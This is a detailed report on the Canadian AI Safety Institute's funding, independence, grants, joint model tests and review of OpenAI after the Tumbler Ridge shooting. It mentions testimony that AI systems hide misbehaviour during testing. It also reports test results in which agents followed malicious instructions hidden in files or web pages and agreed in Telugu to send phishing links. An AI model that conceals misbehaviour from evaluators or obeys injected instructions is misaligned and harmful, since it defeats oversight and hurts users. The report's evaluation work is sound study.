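# The Canadian AI Safety Institute: criticisms and track record, 2024 to 2026

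## What the institute is, and the criticism of its size

The Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute (CAISI) is a federal body that studies the risks of the most capable AI systems and helps test them. François-Philippe Champagne, then innovation minister, launched it in Montréal on 12 November 2024. He had first shown interest in the idea a year earlier at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England, where Britain and the United States announced their own institutes (Hemmadi, 2024, *Canada just launched its own AI safety institute*). The American institute has since been renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, so it now has the same initials as the Canadian one. In this report, "CAISI" refers to the Canadian institute and "US CAISI" to the American one.

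CAISI mostly directs people and organizations that Canada already had. It sits inside Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (ISED), the federal department for industry and research, where a dedicated office oversees the research agenda and deals with institutes abroad. The research is done outside the department, in two streams, according to the Government of Canada's launch press release, *Canada launches Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2024). The Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR), which already ran the national AI research strategy, gives grants to scientists who propose their own questions. The National Research Council of Canada (NRC), the government's research organization, carries out projects that the government chooses, such as work on cybersecurity or joint projects with other countries' institutes. Much of the expertise is at three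 AI institutes that the federal government supports: Mila in Montréal, the Vector Institute in Toronto and Amii in Edmonton.

None of this gives CAISI the power to demand a model from a company, fine a developer or delay a release. The government had planned to give enforcement to a separate office. In April 2024 The Logic, a business newspaper, reported that the coming budget would include C$5.1 million for a new commissioner's office to enforce the proposed Artificial Intelligence and Data Act. The bill was still in committee when CAISI opened, and it died when Parliament was prorogued in January 2025. A government speaker later told the Senate of Canada that the institute was created to better understand the dangers of AI and to set up "real guardrails" against them. The first aim fits CAISI's mandate. CAISI can also recommend guardrails, but putting them in place requires either a law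 or a company's consent.

### Four kinds of access

If an institute has no legal powers, its findings depend on what developers let it see. Arguments about CAISI often confuse four different things.

Anyone can test the *public product* without permission, and this access is more useful than it sounds. Steven Adler, who worked on safety at OpenAI for four years, told the House of Commons Standing Committee on Access to Information, Privacy and Ethics in January 2026 that ChatGPT had been reinforcing users' paranoid delusions, that OpenAI had not tested for this, and that he had run suitable tests himself for less than a dollar (*Evidence*, 2026). However, testers with only this access can't examine a model until after its release, and they see it only through any filters the company has added.

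A company's *internal documents* are its safety protocols, test results and rules for handling dangerous users. They show what the company decided, which someone testing the model can only guess. Adler, who helped build OpenAI's tool for detecting harmful content, told the committee that companies like to talk about what their guardrails make possible, which differs from what they do in practice. Documents can help an outsider compare the two, but they cannot show how the model behaves, and the company usually chooses which ones to hand over.

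*Pre-deployment access* is permission to test a model before its public release, while a bad result can still change the release. Hemmadi reported that eight major developers agreed at Bletchley to give the British institute (now the UK AI Security Institute, or UK AISI) this access, but that the institute then had trouble getting it. The American institute announced an understanding with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024. On the day CAISI launched, a senior official, speaking anonymously, told Hemmadi that the Canadian government was still working out which risks CAISI would check for and whether it would try to assess systems before release at all.

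Another kind of access is *deeper access to the model itself*, which can mean a version with the safety filters off, a view of its internal computations, or its weights, the numbers that store what it has learned. Adler also gave MPs a reason to want this, saying that AI systems are learning to hide their misbehaviour during testing, which is hard to notice for a tester who can only ask questions. Early access and deep access do not always come together. An institute might get a model weeks before release but only be able to type prompts. If a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone with enough computing power can examine its internals, but only after release.

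Anyone with a laptop and a good idea can test a public chatbot, but testing an unreleased frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time) takes secure computers, a great deal of processing time and specialists who can drop other work. CAISI's ability to do this testing therefore depends partly on how much money it has and what the money is for.

### The budget

The federal budget of April 2024 gave CAISI an initial C$50 million over five years, or C$10 million a year on average. More than half was for grants. Brooks (2024), in *Government of Canada announces Canadian AI Safety Institute*, and Hemmadi both put CIFAR's share at C$27 million, which is 54 percent of the total, or about C$5.4 million a year. The remaining C$23 million, or C$4.6 million a year, was for the office in ISED, the NRC's projects, work with other countries and any testing that the government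 directs.

Outside the CIFAR grants, the institute's budget of C$4.6 million a year would pay for 23 researchers, with nothing left for computing or travel. This assumes that each researcher costs C$200,000 a year with overheads, which is probably not a high figure for people whom AI companies also want to hire. The real capacity may be larger, because the NRC can lend staff and equipment that it already pays for. ISED's briefing notes mention the "dedicated office" but give no headcount for it. For comparison, the 2025 budget proposed C$4.5 million a year for Statistics Canada's program for measuring AI and technology.

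CAISI was also a small item in the package that created it. ISED's *Question Period Note* (2026), a briefing that helps the minister answer questions in Parliament, lists the 2024 budget's five AI measures, which add up to the C$2.4 billion the government advertised.

| AI measure in the 2024 budget | C$ million | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power for researchers and companies | 2,000 | 83% |
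| Help for AI start-ups through regional agencies | 200 | 8% |
| NRC program to help smaller firms build and use AI | 100 | 4% |
| Training for workers whom AI affects | 50 | 2% |
| CAISI | 50 | 2% |

The split between grants and other spending also matters for comparisons with institutes abroad. Britain and the United States set up theirs partly to test models that developers hand over voluntarily, while most of CAISI's first budget pays for university-style safety research. That research is useful, but comparing the full C$50 million with the budget of UK AISI, the usual comparison, overstates Canada's funding for similar work a little. At most C$23 million is available for government-directed testing, and that sum also has to cover other expenses.

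On 4 June 2026 the government published a new national AI strategy, AI for All, with another C$50 million for CAISI. ISED's *Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* lists three purposes for the money: tracking emerging risks, advancing technical research and conducting "transparent evaluations of AI models". Four days later, ISED's briefing note had "transparency evaluations" instead. The change may be a slip, but it alters the meaning. Outsiders can inspect a transparent evaluation, while a transparency evaluation measures how open a developer is about its model and could itself go unpublished. The Prime Minister used the strategy's wording when announcing the plan, so the government is probably promising evaluations that the public can see.

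The money is new to CAISI. In the briefing note, ISED calls it "an additional $50 million" and lists the original C$50 million separately. It is harder to tell whether the money is new to the treasury, because departments sometimes pay for new commitments out of funds they already hold. For example, the 2025 budget proposed to cover the Statistics Canada program entirely from existing departmental resources.

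A bigger gap is that neither the strategy nor the briefing note gives a period for spending the C$50 million. The Prime Minister described AI for All as a plan for the next five years, but he was referring to the strategy as a whole. If the government spends the new money over five years starting in 2026, CAISI's budget will roughly double to about C$20 million a year while the old and new funds overlap. If it spends most of the money after CAISI's first five years of funding end, the budget will stay at about C$10 million a year for longer, which is closer to a renewal. The word "expand" in the strategy suggests the first reading, but nobody outside government can confirm it without a schedule.

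Even on the generous reading, CAISI's share of federal AI funding has hardly changed. A government spokesperson put the strategy's new and expanded funding at C$2.3 billion, according to a news report on the website of FIPA, a privacy and access-to-information association in British Columbia. If CAISI's C$50 million is part of that total, its share is again about 2 percent. The same strategy gave the national AI institutes C$130 million to turn research into companies (McLauchlan, 2026, *National AI institutes get funding and talent boost from AI strategy*). Three weeks earlier, the government had announced C$66 million in computing subsidies for 44 projects at small and medium-sized firms, more than CAISI's first budget.

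### Is it too small?

The experts who assessed CAISI at its launch did not criticise its funding, and the case that it is too small rests more on the arithmetic above than on their assessments. Writing in Tech Policy Press a month after the launch, da Mota and Cass-Beggs (2024), in *Initial Takeaways from the Canadian AI Safety Institute Launch*, called it an essential building block and took the C$50 million as given. Both work at the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank that had recommended many of the institute's features in April 2024. The launch release quoted Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who founded Mila and advises the government, calling for "substantial investment" in AI safety research and describing CAISI as an important step in that direction.

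The government can reasonably reply that the C$50 million adds to much larger spending. ISED's *Question Period Note* (2024) describes CAISI's model as "designed to leverage existing resources and partnerships". Ottawa has put about C$742 million into its national AI research strategy since 2017. In a briefing dated 3 December 2025, ISED (2025) gave a wider total of C$3 billion, which includes talent and digital infrastructure. A safety grant to a professor at Mila supports more research than it could fund alone, because other programs have already paid for much of the salary, the students and the computers.

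I think the critics have no good answer to this reply on research grants, and it would be silly to judge the CIFAR stream as if it had to build its own laboratories. The reply is weaker for testing. When a developer offers a model two weeks before release, testing it requires a dedicated team, and a professor with a three-year grant and a teaching load can't replace one.

ISED's other reply is that Canada need not do everything itself. CAISI is a founding member of the International Network, the group of government AI safety institutes that first met in San Francisco in November 2024. In its 2024 note, ISED describes joint projects and shared findings as a way "to multiply our impact". For example, CAISI contributed tests in Cantonese, Farsi and Telugu to a joint exercise led by Singapore and the UK on how models behave in different languages, according to ISED's *Question Period Note* (2025).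 CAISI also signed a C$1 million partnership with UK AISI in July 2025 to fund research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend.

Hemmadi reported that leading AI firms had also pushed for the institutes to cooperate, so that they would not have to submit their models to each one separately. Ten governments running the same test on the same model would be a poor use of public money, and a country of Canada's size has more to gain than most from splitting the work. But sharing makes Canada dependent on its partners. It gets only the results they are free to pass on, about the risks they chose to examine, and a developer that gives one government access to a model may set terms on who else learns the findings. Sharing helps a small budget go further in research and standards, but it is less useful when a minister needs an answer about a particular model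 within a week.

### Focus and independence

Da Mota and Cass-Beggs's complaint was about priorities. They argued that CAISI should concentrate on the most severe global risks, which countries can handle only together, such as people losing control of advanced AI or misusing it to cause a catastrophe. They also wanted part of the research to address governance: who should decide when developers may build systems with dangerous capabilities, how to weigh public safety against benefits, and how governments should act together in an emergency. Canada has plenty of lawyers and social scientists who could work on this. Part of their argument was economic. Canada is unlikely to produce the next OpenAI, because building the next generation of general-purpose models may cost tens of billions of dollars, but it can afford to be very good at safety research, verification and evaluation.

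Melika Carroll, head of global government affairs at Cohere, the Toronto company that is Canada's main developer of large language models, argued for the opposite emphasis. She told Hemmadi that CAISI should focus on "real-world risk and applications". Testing takes a start-up time and money, she reasoned, so start-ups are more likely to take part if the tests cover what their customers ask about, such as privacy, security and bias. Her argument serves Cohere's interests, but the constraint is real because CAISI depends on companies volunteering.

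CAISI has responded by doing some of both. Elissa Strome, who runs the national AI strategy at CIFAR, said at the launch that bias and AI-generated disinformation needed urgent work and that the institute "can't ignore" existential risks either. CIFAR used the international scientific report on advanced AI led by Bengio as its first guide to priorities, and its program funds social science as well as computer science, which partly addresses the point about governance. By late 2025 the NRC had started 13 projects, on subjects from deepfake detection to autonomous AI agents. That range is defensible for a national institute, but it spreads the money thinly. Dividing C$23 million among 13 projects gives each less than C$1.8 million over five years, even with nothing spent on the Ottawa office or new projects.

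Wyatt Tessari L'Allié made the complaint about focus more sharply. He founded AI Governance and Safety Canada, a non-profit that urges preparation for smarter-than-human AI, and he appeared before the Commons ethics committee on 26 January 2026. An MP asked him whether Canada's mix of research money, safety institutes and governance frameworks was a solid foundation for the next five to ten years. He replied that CAISI and the voluntary codes of conduct were good steps forward but "still reactions to today's AI or yesterday's AI", and that a vision of where the technology was heading was missing. He made no other comment on the institute, its budget or its independence. Much of what he asked for, such as groundwork for an international treaty, is a job for diplomats and the cabinet.

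Mark Schaan, ISED's associate deputy minister, gave the committee the government's view in testimony published on openparliament.ca. Asked about the future of AI, including what he called "super AI", he said that CAISI was "very aware of the possibilities AI offers". He pointed to the advisory council's subcommittee on safe AI, where Bengio sits, and to the government's good relationship with LawZero, Bengio's non-profit for safe-by-design AI. This is weak evidence, because awareness and good relations with Bengio don't amount to a research program. Stronger evidence for the government's view came in June 2026, when tracking emerging risks became one of the three stated purposes of CAISI's new funding. That would address Tessari L'Allié's point directly if the money arrives soon enough.

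CAISI's structure gives reason to ask whether it is too close to its department, though neither Tessari L'Allié nor da Mota and Cass-Beggs raised the question. The minister responsible for CAISI is also responsible for getting Canadians to use AI, and AI for All has a target of raising business adoption from 12 to 60 percent by 2034. It also commits the government to keeping Canadian foundation models in Canada and helping to sell them abroad, which in practice means Cohere's models. ISED's 2025 note cites a memorandum with Cohere as an example of CAISI's partnerships for safety research and testing. The 2026 note describes a memorandum with Cohere, signed in August 2025 and apparently the same one, as a way to explore using AI tools in public services. ISED therefore promotes Cohere and is a prospective customer, while also housing the people who might have to report that a Cohere model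 is unsafe.

CAISI has some protections, and its position inside a ministry is not unusual, since UK AISI sits inside one too. CIFAR, which is outside government, spends more than half of the original budget. The research council that guides it includes outside experts, but also representatives of the NRC and the three national AI institutes, which stand to receive some of the money. A separate advisory group can only make recommendations on CAISI's research priorities. These arrangements protect the choice of research topics fairly well, but they do much less to protect a test result that embarrasses the minister, because the government directs the NRC's projects by design.

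AI for All drew plenty of criticism when it came out, but very little of it concerned CAISI. The critics in *AI strategy includes few measures to head off harms, critics warn* (Osman, 2026) objected to missing detail on protecting children, privacy and jobs, and none of them mentioned the institute. Taylor Owen of McGill University, a member of the government's own AI task force, called the plan in substance "an AI adoption strategy" and contrasted its vague protections with computing plans that the government could specify to the dollar. CAISI is a partial exception, because the C$50 million for the institute is the only one of the ten actions under the strategy's pillar on protecting Canadians that has a dollar figure.

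## What the institute has funded and published

CAISI has mostly paid for other people's research and helped with tests that other governments led. Only a small part of its public output comes from its own office. The table lists the dated items from the institute's launch to July 2026.

| Date | Item | Whose work |
|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Results of a test of two AI models in ten languages, and an inventory of risk assessment tools | International Network, including Canada |
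| June 2025 | Ten Catalyst grants | CIFAR grantees |
| July 2025 | Research agenda on AI-generated content | CAISI and Australia, for the International Network |
| July 2025 | Results of a test of AI agents | International Network, including Canada |
| July 2025 | Partnership with UK AISI | Agreement |
| August 2025 | Memorandum with Cohere | Agreement |
| November 2025 | Two Solution Networks | CIFAR grantees |
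| February 2026 | Four grants for alignment research | CIFAR grantees |
| March 2026 | Eight more Catalyst grants | CIFAR grantees |
| July 2026 | Guidance on reporting evaluations | CAISI |

The institute's own work is hard to separate from the NRC's. The reports on the joint tests credit the Canadian share to "Canada AISI". But joint testing belongs to the government-directed stream, which ISED runs through a memorandum with the NRC, so NRC researchers probably did much of the Canadian work. In July 2026 the institute's web page did not list the NRC's 13 projects or link to their results, although NRC scientists may have published some of those results in journals.

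The page links to a memorandum on AI safety collaboration between the Canadian and Australian industry departments. Like the agreements with Cohere and UK AISI, it is a promise to work together, and it counts as output only once it leads to results. The collaboration with Australia has done so, since the two countries lead the International Network's research on AI-generated content and produced its agenda on the subject.

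### The CIFAR grants

In January 2025, CIFAR expected its first grants to fund up to six one-year projects with up to C$100,000 each (Hemmadi, 2025, *Major report warns that rapid AI advances are upping the tech's risks*). On 4 June it announced ten grants, all of C$100,000. Each can support up to two postdoctoral researchers (Brooks, 2025, *CIFAR announces first AI safety Catalyst Grants under new national program*). A grant of that size pays for early-career researchers but leaves little for computing.

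The larger awards go to Solution Networks, teams from several universities that must build something people can use. CIFAR announced two on 19 November 2025, each with C$700,000 over two years (Brooks, 2025, *CIFAR launches new AI safety Networks to address synthetic evidence*). One deals with fake evidence in court. The other, which Canada's International Development Research Centre co-funds, deals with language models that misread Nigerian Pidgin English as toxic or offensive.

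The twelve projects total C$2.4 million, the figure that *A Year of Impact for AI Safety in Canada* (Davidson, 2026) gives for 2025. That is 9 percent of CIFAR's C$27 million, and less than half of what CIFAR would spend in a year if it spread the money evenly over five years. Actual spending may be higher. Davidson's highlights of the year include a Mila project on the risks of companion chatbots and a Vector Institute study of 11 leading AI models. Neither is among the twelve, so the program probably also funds some work at the national institutes.

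The pace picked up a little in 2026. In February CIFAR gave four alignment projects C$165,000 each for one year, with a possible second year, as its part of an international fund that UK AISI leads (Brooks, 2026, *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative*). In March it added eight Catalyst projects worth just over C$1 million in all (Davidson, 2026, *CIFAR awards over $1M to support sociotechnical challenges in AI safety*). By then the terms had changed to up to C$70,000 a year for up to two years (CIFAR, 2025).

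That makes 24 projects and roughly C$4.1 million, or 15 percent of the allocation, after more than a quarter of the first five years. Grant programs normally start slowly because researchers have to apply, reviewers have to choose projects and universities have to hire. But CIFAR will have to give out money much faster in the remaining years to avoid leaving a good deal of it unspent.

### What the grantees are trying to find out

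The co-directors of the courts network are Ebrahim Bagheri, a professor at the University of Toronto, and Maura Grossman, a research professor of computer science at Waterloo who also teaches law. Grossman divides AI evidence into two kinds, according to Canadian Lawyer's *An AI safety solution network is designing a framework*. In the first, everyone agrees that a party used AI, and the dispute is about whether the tool was valid, reliable or biased. In the second, which is harder, one side insists that a video is genuine and the other says the events in it never happened.

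The team wants to build a free, open-source tool that helps with the harder disputes and that people without a lawyer can use. Commercial detectors are opaque and largely unreliable, according to CFJC Today's *Real or fake?* (2025). Grossman wants a tool that "knows when it's not sure about its output". That seems to me the right priority, because a detector that wrongly flags a real video could discredit a truthful witness, and a judge may find it hard to ignore a confident score. The funding runs until late 2027, and in December 2025 the tool was still a plan.

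Bei Jiang of the University of Alberta is working on failures too rare for ordinary tests to catch. If a model breaks its safety rules once in a million conversations, someone who tries 10,000 prompts has a 99 percent chance of seeing no failures, yet a product with 100 million conversations a day would fail about 100 times daily. Jiang proposes to estimate such rates with statistical tools made for rare events, which people who evaluate language models seldom use. These methods typically make the rare event more common during the test, then correct for that when calculating the rate. If this works for language models, it would be directly useful to CAISI, because a regulator or minister can't do much with the finding that a model passed every test.

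Bengio's project uses generative flow networks to look for the hidden reasons behind what people and AI systems say. These models learn to propose many different explanations, producing better ones more often. The plan is to check how accurate the explanations are and eventually build a monitor for AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with tools.

CIFAR's announcements up to March 2026 describe the aims of these three projects but no findings. Davidson's summary of the first year gives figures for money, projects and experts, and even the more advanced-sounding work, such as a tool for spotting foreign disinformation campaigns, was still in development. Researchers would publish papers from the grants under their own names, so the absence of those papers from CAISI's page does not show that the grants produced nothing.

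All eight March 2026 projects approach safety through the social sciences or humanities, and some address the kind of governance questions that da Mota and Cass-Beggs had raised. One team is working out how governments could certify AI for particular professional roles. Another will test whether repeated conversations with the same chatbot change voters' political views more than a single conversation does.

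### Testing with other governments

CAISI's clearest work on model evaluation is in the joint tests of the International Network, now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The American, British and Singaporean institutes led the network's pilot test, which was complete by 20 November 2024, eight days after CAISI's launch (Singapore AI Safety Institute's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024)). Canada had a documented part in the next two tests.

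The better documented one examined whether a model's safeguards still work when people write to it in languages other than English. Its results came out around the Paris AI summit of February 2025, and the fullest account is *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026). The participants tested Mistral Large and Gemma 2, whose developers had published the weights, so nobody needed special access. The full set of 699 prompts covered privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, non-violent crime and jailbreaking (tricking a model into breaking its rules). Singapore's institute ran the prompts in ten languages: Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu. Another AI model judged each answer, and human annotators checked its verdicts and overruled it where they disagreed.

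On average, 85.1 percent of one model's answers were acceptable and 73.7 percent of the other's. The report doesn't reveal which model got which score. Scores in other languages were generally slightly lower than in English, but all stayed within about 10 to 15 percent of it. Jailbreaking was the weakest area, and in Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili at least one model gave acceptable answers only about half the time. The AI judge was also unreliable in some languages, disagreeing with the human annotators on 18.9 percent of the Japanese answers and 15 percent of the Telugu ones.

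Canada translated prompts into Cantonese and Farsi, judged the answers and wrote the analysis, but it did not run the models. Its sections on the two languages cover only part of the prompt set, but they are careful and are most useful for the flaws they identify in the test itself. The models rarely answered Cantonese prompts in Cantonese. One replied entirely in English half the time and entirely in Mandarin 42 percent of the time, so the test partly measured safety in the wrong language.

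The Canadian annotators also found that some of the scoring rules made little sense. One model explained how to make a fake video of a public figure to spread false news, and the answer passed because it came with a warning. A prompt about copying T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* was meant to get the models to infringe copyright, but the poem has been out of copyright in Canada since 2016.

The Canadians compared 496 pairs of English and Farsi answers and found 21 where only the English answer was acceptable. Most of those 21 Farsi answers were broadly safe but included a bad detail. When a user asked about a neighbour who was making unlicensed guns, the English answer advised avoiding contact and reporting it, while the Farsi answer suggested talking to the neighbour. The AI judge missed these details. It also gave different verdicts on the English and Farsi versions of a ballad about a man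 defending his town with illegal ammunition. The hero was called Caleb in the English version and had an Afghan name in the Farsi one.

The other test, which the network published for its July 2025 meeting in Vancouver, dealt with AI agents. In the part on fraud and leaks of private information, Seah, Zheng and colleagues gave two unnamed models 156 tasks in each of nine languages (*Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains*, 2026). An agent passed by refusing a malicious task, ignoring a malicious instruction hidden in a file or web page, or safely finishing a harmless job. On average, one model passed 46 percent of the tasks and the other 23 percent. These low pass rates are partly due to clumsiness, because an agent also failed if it tried to do a harmless job and couldn't work the tools.

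Canada analysed the Farsi and Telugu results. In Telugu, both agents agreed to pose as a phone company's customer service and send a customer a fake link for resetting a payment PIN, though both had refused the same request in English. In Farsi, agents sometimes looked safer than in English, but the Canadian team found that this was because they were worse at carrying out the hidden malicious instructions. The team expects the models to become less safe in Farsi as they become more capable in it. I find this the most valuable result in Canada's share of the testing, because anyone looking only at the scores would have concluded the opposite.

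The cybersecurity part of the same test used two other models. British, European Union and Australian teams ran that part, and Canada helped analyse the results.

### The July 2026 guidance

On 8 July 2026, nearly 20 months after the launch, CAISI posted what its page calls "our first blog post", though the joint tests and the research agenda had come out a year or more earlier. On 11 July it was still the only post on the page. It is part of a series, and the French, Singaporean and EU members of the network wrote the other parts.

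The Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?* recommends that anyone who tests an AI system be as open as possible by default. Evaluators should explain the test's purpose, the kind of use it represents, how they measured the results, and which model version and settings they used. They should also disclose the test's limits and any ties to the developer.

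The advice on uncertainty is the most concrete. If a model gets 83 of 100 questions right, the guidance puts the 95 percent confidence interval at 74 to 89, which is roughly the range of scores to expect on similar sets of questions. Another model that gets 87 may therefore be no better. This needs repeating because companies' launch announcements often include bar charts of models that score only a point or two apart.

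The guidance advises keeping private any data that could help someone build a weapon, working methods for jailbreaking a model, and enough of the test questions to stop developers from training on them. It suggests sharing less with the public than with trusted governments, and giving developers the details they need to fix a problem.

This advice is sensible but not very original, and the post cites similar guidance from the American standards agency and the International Network. The joint tests Canada had worked on would not fully meet it. The agent test kept its models anonymous, the multilingual test named its two models but did not show which score belonged to which, and both relied mainly on a single run in each language. They came out long before the guidance, so the gap may only show that the institutes learned from them. CAISI's next evaluation will better show whether it follows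 its own advice.

### Is the output thin?

CAISI has done some parts of its stated job better than others. On its page, it promises research through CIFAR, government-directed projects (including joint testing), and guidance for developers, users and the public. The grants clearly fulfil the promise of research. They also make credible ISED's claim that work has begun on all three of the institute's priorities for 2025-26: assessing the risks of AI systems, studying how they work and interact with the world, and finding ways to make them safer. CAISI has done much less to fulfil the promise of guidance, because one post for professional evaluators doesn't help a school or a hospital decide whether to trust a chatbot.

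The criticism is strongest on evaluation. In July 2026 CAISI's page listed no evaluation of a named frontier model under the institute's own name. The closest work was the Vector Institute's study of 11 models, which is Vector's own, and the multilingual test, which used two models that were not among the most capable of their time. Yet OECD's *Canadian AI Safety Institute (CAISI Canada)* (2026) describes the technical evaluation of advanced models as one of CAISI's three core activities. CAISI's page describes a more modest role in joint testing, so part of the gap comes from outsiders expecting a Canadian version of UK AISI. That excuse became weaker in June 2026, when the government promised new money for evaluations.

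Research takes years, and for the grants this is a convincing reply. By December 2026 only the ten original Catalyst projects would have reached the end of their planned funding, and the Solution Networks have another year to go. The national institutes had to hire people first. Amii spent 2025 building "the foundations" of its trust and safety program, according to Lefaivre Škopac (2026), in *Amii Trust & Safety*. But this reply doesn't apply to model testing, where a team with the right staff and computers can produce a result in weeks.

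Another reply is that CAISI may have done work that it can't publish. Government-directed projects can involve cybersecurity, a developer may share information only in confidence, and a report on how to break a model's safeguards could help criminals. The lack of published evaluations therefore doesn't prove that CAISI has evaluated nothing. However, under the institute's own guidance, evaluators who withhold sensitive details should still describe the data and set-up in general terms. CAISI could disclose how many models it has tested and for what kinds of risk without revealing sensitive details, which would settle much of the argument. Its promised report on OpenAI will show how much it is willing to disclose about a single company.

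An auditor could also examine the confidential work, but the government's main review of its AI programs does not. *Evaluation of the Pan-Canadian Artificial Intelligence Strategy 2.0* (2025), from Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (ISED), does not list CAISI among the bodies and funding in its scope, so its favourable findings about Canadian AI research do not apply to the institute. Federal law required that evaluation and probably requires an eventual evaluation of the CIFAR grants, because ISED pays for them through the same kind of funding agreement. The requirement may not cover the testing and the NRC projects, which have the thinnest public record.

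## The review of OpenAI after the Tumbler Ridge shooting

As far as the public record shows, OpenAI is the only company the government has asked CAISI to review. The request followed one of the worst mass shootings in Canadian history. On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, a village in British Columbia, killed her mother and younger brother at home, then five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school, and then herself. Later that month, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had known about her disturbing conversations with ChatGPT since June 2025 but had not told the police until after the attack.

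Ann O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice-president of global policy, described the company's review in a letter to Evan Solomon, Canada's AI minister. An automated system flagged the shooter's account in June 2025. Human reviewers banned her for breaking OpenAI's rules but did not refer her to the police, because they did not see the "credible and imminent planning" that the company required. She opened a second account, which OpenAI discovered only after her name became public, although it has a system for detecting banned users who return.

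Both failures were in how OpenAI handled accounts, which is a separate issue from how ChatGPT replied to her. As of March, OpenAI had not shared the conversations with the public or the Canadian government, according to BetaKit's *OpenAI sets new safety standards following Solomon meeting*.

### Promises under pressure

Solomon summoned OpenAI's safety team to Ottawa, where he and three other ministers met them on 24 February. According to Bloomberg's *Canada Wants OpenAI to Give Safety Proposals After Mass Shooting* (2026), he complained afterwards that the company had presented "no substantial new safety measures". Osman (2026) reported in *OpenAI pledges stronger safety protocols in the wake of the Tumbler Ridge* that the ministers threatened to change the law quickly if OpenAI did not improve. O'Leary's letter came two days after the meeting, and on 4 March Solomon had a video call with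 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive.

| Subject | OpenAI's letter, 26 February | Solomon's account of the call, 4 March |
|---|---|---|
| Telling the police | Keep improving the criteria with Canadian officials and experts | Apply the new criteria to cases flagged earlier; assess how to include Canadian experts in reviewing high-risk cases |
| Contact with the police | Direct points of contact | A direct point of contact with the RCMP, the federal police |
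| Users in distress | Point them to local help | The same |
| Banned users who return | Better detection, with regular checks of the automated thresholds | A full report on the systems OpenAI is developing |

The promise to review old cases may be the most important of these. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had made its criteria more flexible because a user planning violence may never mention the target, means and timing to a chatbot. She said the company would report the account it banned in June 2025 under the new criteria. But she dated the work with outside experts to "several months ago". OpenAI may therefore have loosened its criteria before the attack without checking the accounts it had already banned.

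Solomon said Altman had told him the reassessment was under way. *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons* (Osman, 2026) reported that OpenAI would not comment on the request. OpenAI's spokesperson also did not give BetaKit specific confirmation of the promise.

Political pressure clearly drew commitments from OpenAI quickly. Altman later apologised to the town in a public letter (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Sam Altman apologizes to Canadian town where OpenAI failed to alert police*). None of this shows that CAISI was useful, because the ministers had won most of the commitments before they brought the institute in.

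### What the institute was supposed to examine

In a statement after the call, quoted at length in Ernst's *OpenAI makes changes to safeguard Canadians, says Solomon*, Solomon promised to ask CAISI to "examine OpenAI's model and provide expert technical advice to my office". BetaKit reported that CAISI would examine the report OpenAI had promised on its new systems. Osman described the task as assessing the company's new safety protocols.

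Reviewing the protocols is a different job from testing ChatGPT. Given what the public knew in March, the protocols were the right place to start, since testing ChatGPT would not have explained why nobody called the police.

On 10 April, at a Liberal Party convention in Montréal, Solomon said that CAISI now had access to all of OpenAI's "protocols" and was working on a report. "We will get accountability," he said, as Karadeglija (2026) reported in *Minister says AI safety institute now looking at OpenAI protocols*.

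Twenty days later, Solomon corrected himself and said the process wasn't finished. CAISI was still working on "the parameters of exactly what they're going to get from OpenAI", according to Lethbridge News Now's *Ottawa will wait for OpenAI info on Tumbler Ridge before regulating* (2026). He indicated that the work included negotiating over sensitive information about algorithms. When reporters asked how far along it was, he said "probably a little beyond negotiating the info".

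His account of the March call had a similar problem. Solomon said in CBC News' *OpenAI CEO expressed 'horror and responsibility' over ChatGPT's ties to Tumbler Ridge* (2026) that Altman had agreed to let Canadian experts into OpenAI's safety office, but his written statement committed the company only to assessing how to include them. Perhaps OpenAI agreed to the April review in principle and the two sides then had to settle the details, which would be normal for confidential material. The correction still matters because access to "all" of the protocols would have been a real achievement for an institute that has no power to demand them.

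### What protocols can and cannot show

This is access to internal documents, one of the four kinds of access. With the protocols, CAISI could compare the old criteria with the new ones. It could also find out whether a reviewer sees a user's whole history or only the flagged messages, who makes the final decision on calling the police, and what OpenAI does to stop a banned user from signing up again. If it also had the June 2025 conversations, it could check O'Leary's claim that the new criteria would have led to a referral.

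CAISI can learn much less from the documents about how staff apply the rules. Applying a word like "imminent" takes judgment, and OpenAI's staff disagreed about this case. Some wanted to alert the police after the ban, according to the Wall Street Journal reporting that Vennavally-Rao (2026) recounts in *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises 'serious questions' about OpenAI*. To see how staff apply the threshold in practice, CAISI would need a sample of past cases with the names removed, including cases that reviewers decided not to refer. Other experts could then judge the cases without knowing what OpenAI did, and CAISI could count how often they disagreed.

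It would also need totals, because people planning an attack are rare. If 100 out of 100 million users were planning one, and an automated system flagged 90 of them along with 0.1 percent of everyone else, reviewers would have to find those 90 among about 100,000 harmless people, more than 1,000 for each real threat. These numbers are invented to illustrate a real difficulty. If OpenAI lowers its threshold for calling the police, it will report more of the real threats, but also more people who were writing a crime novel or having a bad night. The wording of a protocol doesn't show how many people in each group would be reported.

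CAISI could test how the public version of ChatGPT responds to someone who is thinking about violence, which a referral protocol cannot show. However, a test in 2026 might not reproduce how the chatbot behaved in 2025.

Some of the work is also outside CAISI's main field. Its research partners are experts in machine learning and could assess the automated detector, but judging whether a particular person is about to hurt someone is closer to the work of police and psychologists. OpenAI brought in mental health, behavioural and law enforcement experts for its own revision.

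### What happened to the report

Searches on 6 December 2026 found no sign that CAISI had finished its report, given it to the minister or published it, or that the government had acted on it. Solomon's remarks on 30 April appear to be the last public update, though he may have said more to a parliamentary committee without the press reporting it.

CAISI may still have done the work. Solomon had asked for the advice to go to his own office. In the remarks that reporters quoted, he promised a report and accountability but did not promise to publish anything.

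The government could at least say whether the review is finished and whether OpenAI refused to provide anything. If the whole review stays private, the people of Tumbler Ridge will have no way to judge OpenAI's answers to the minister.

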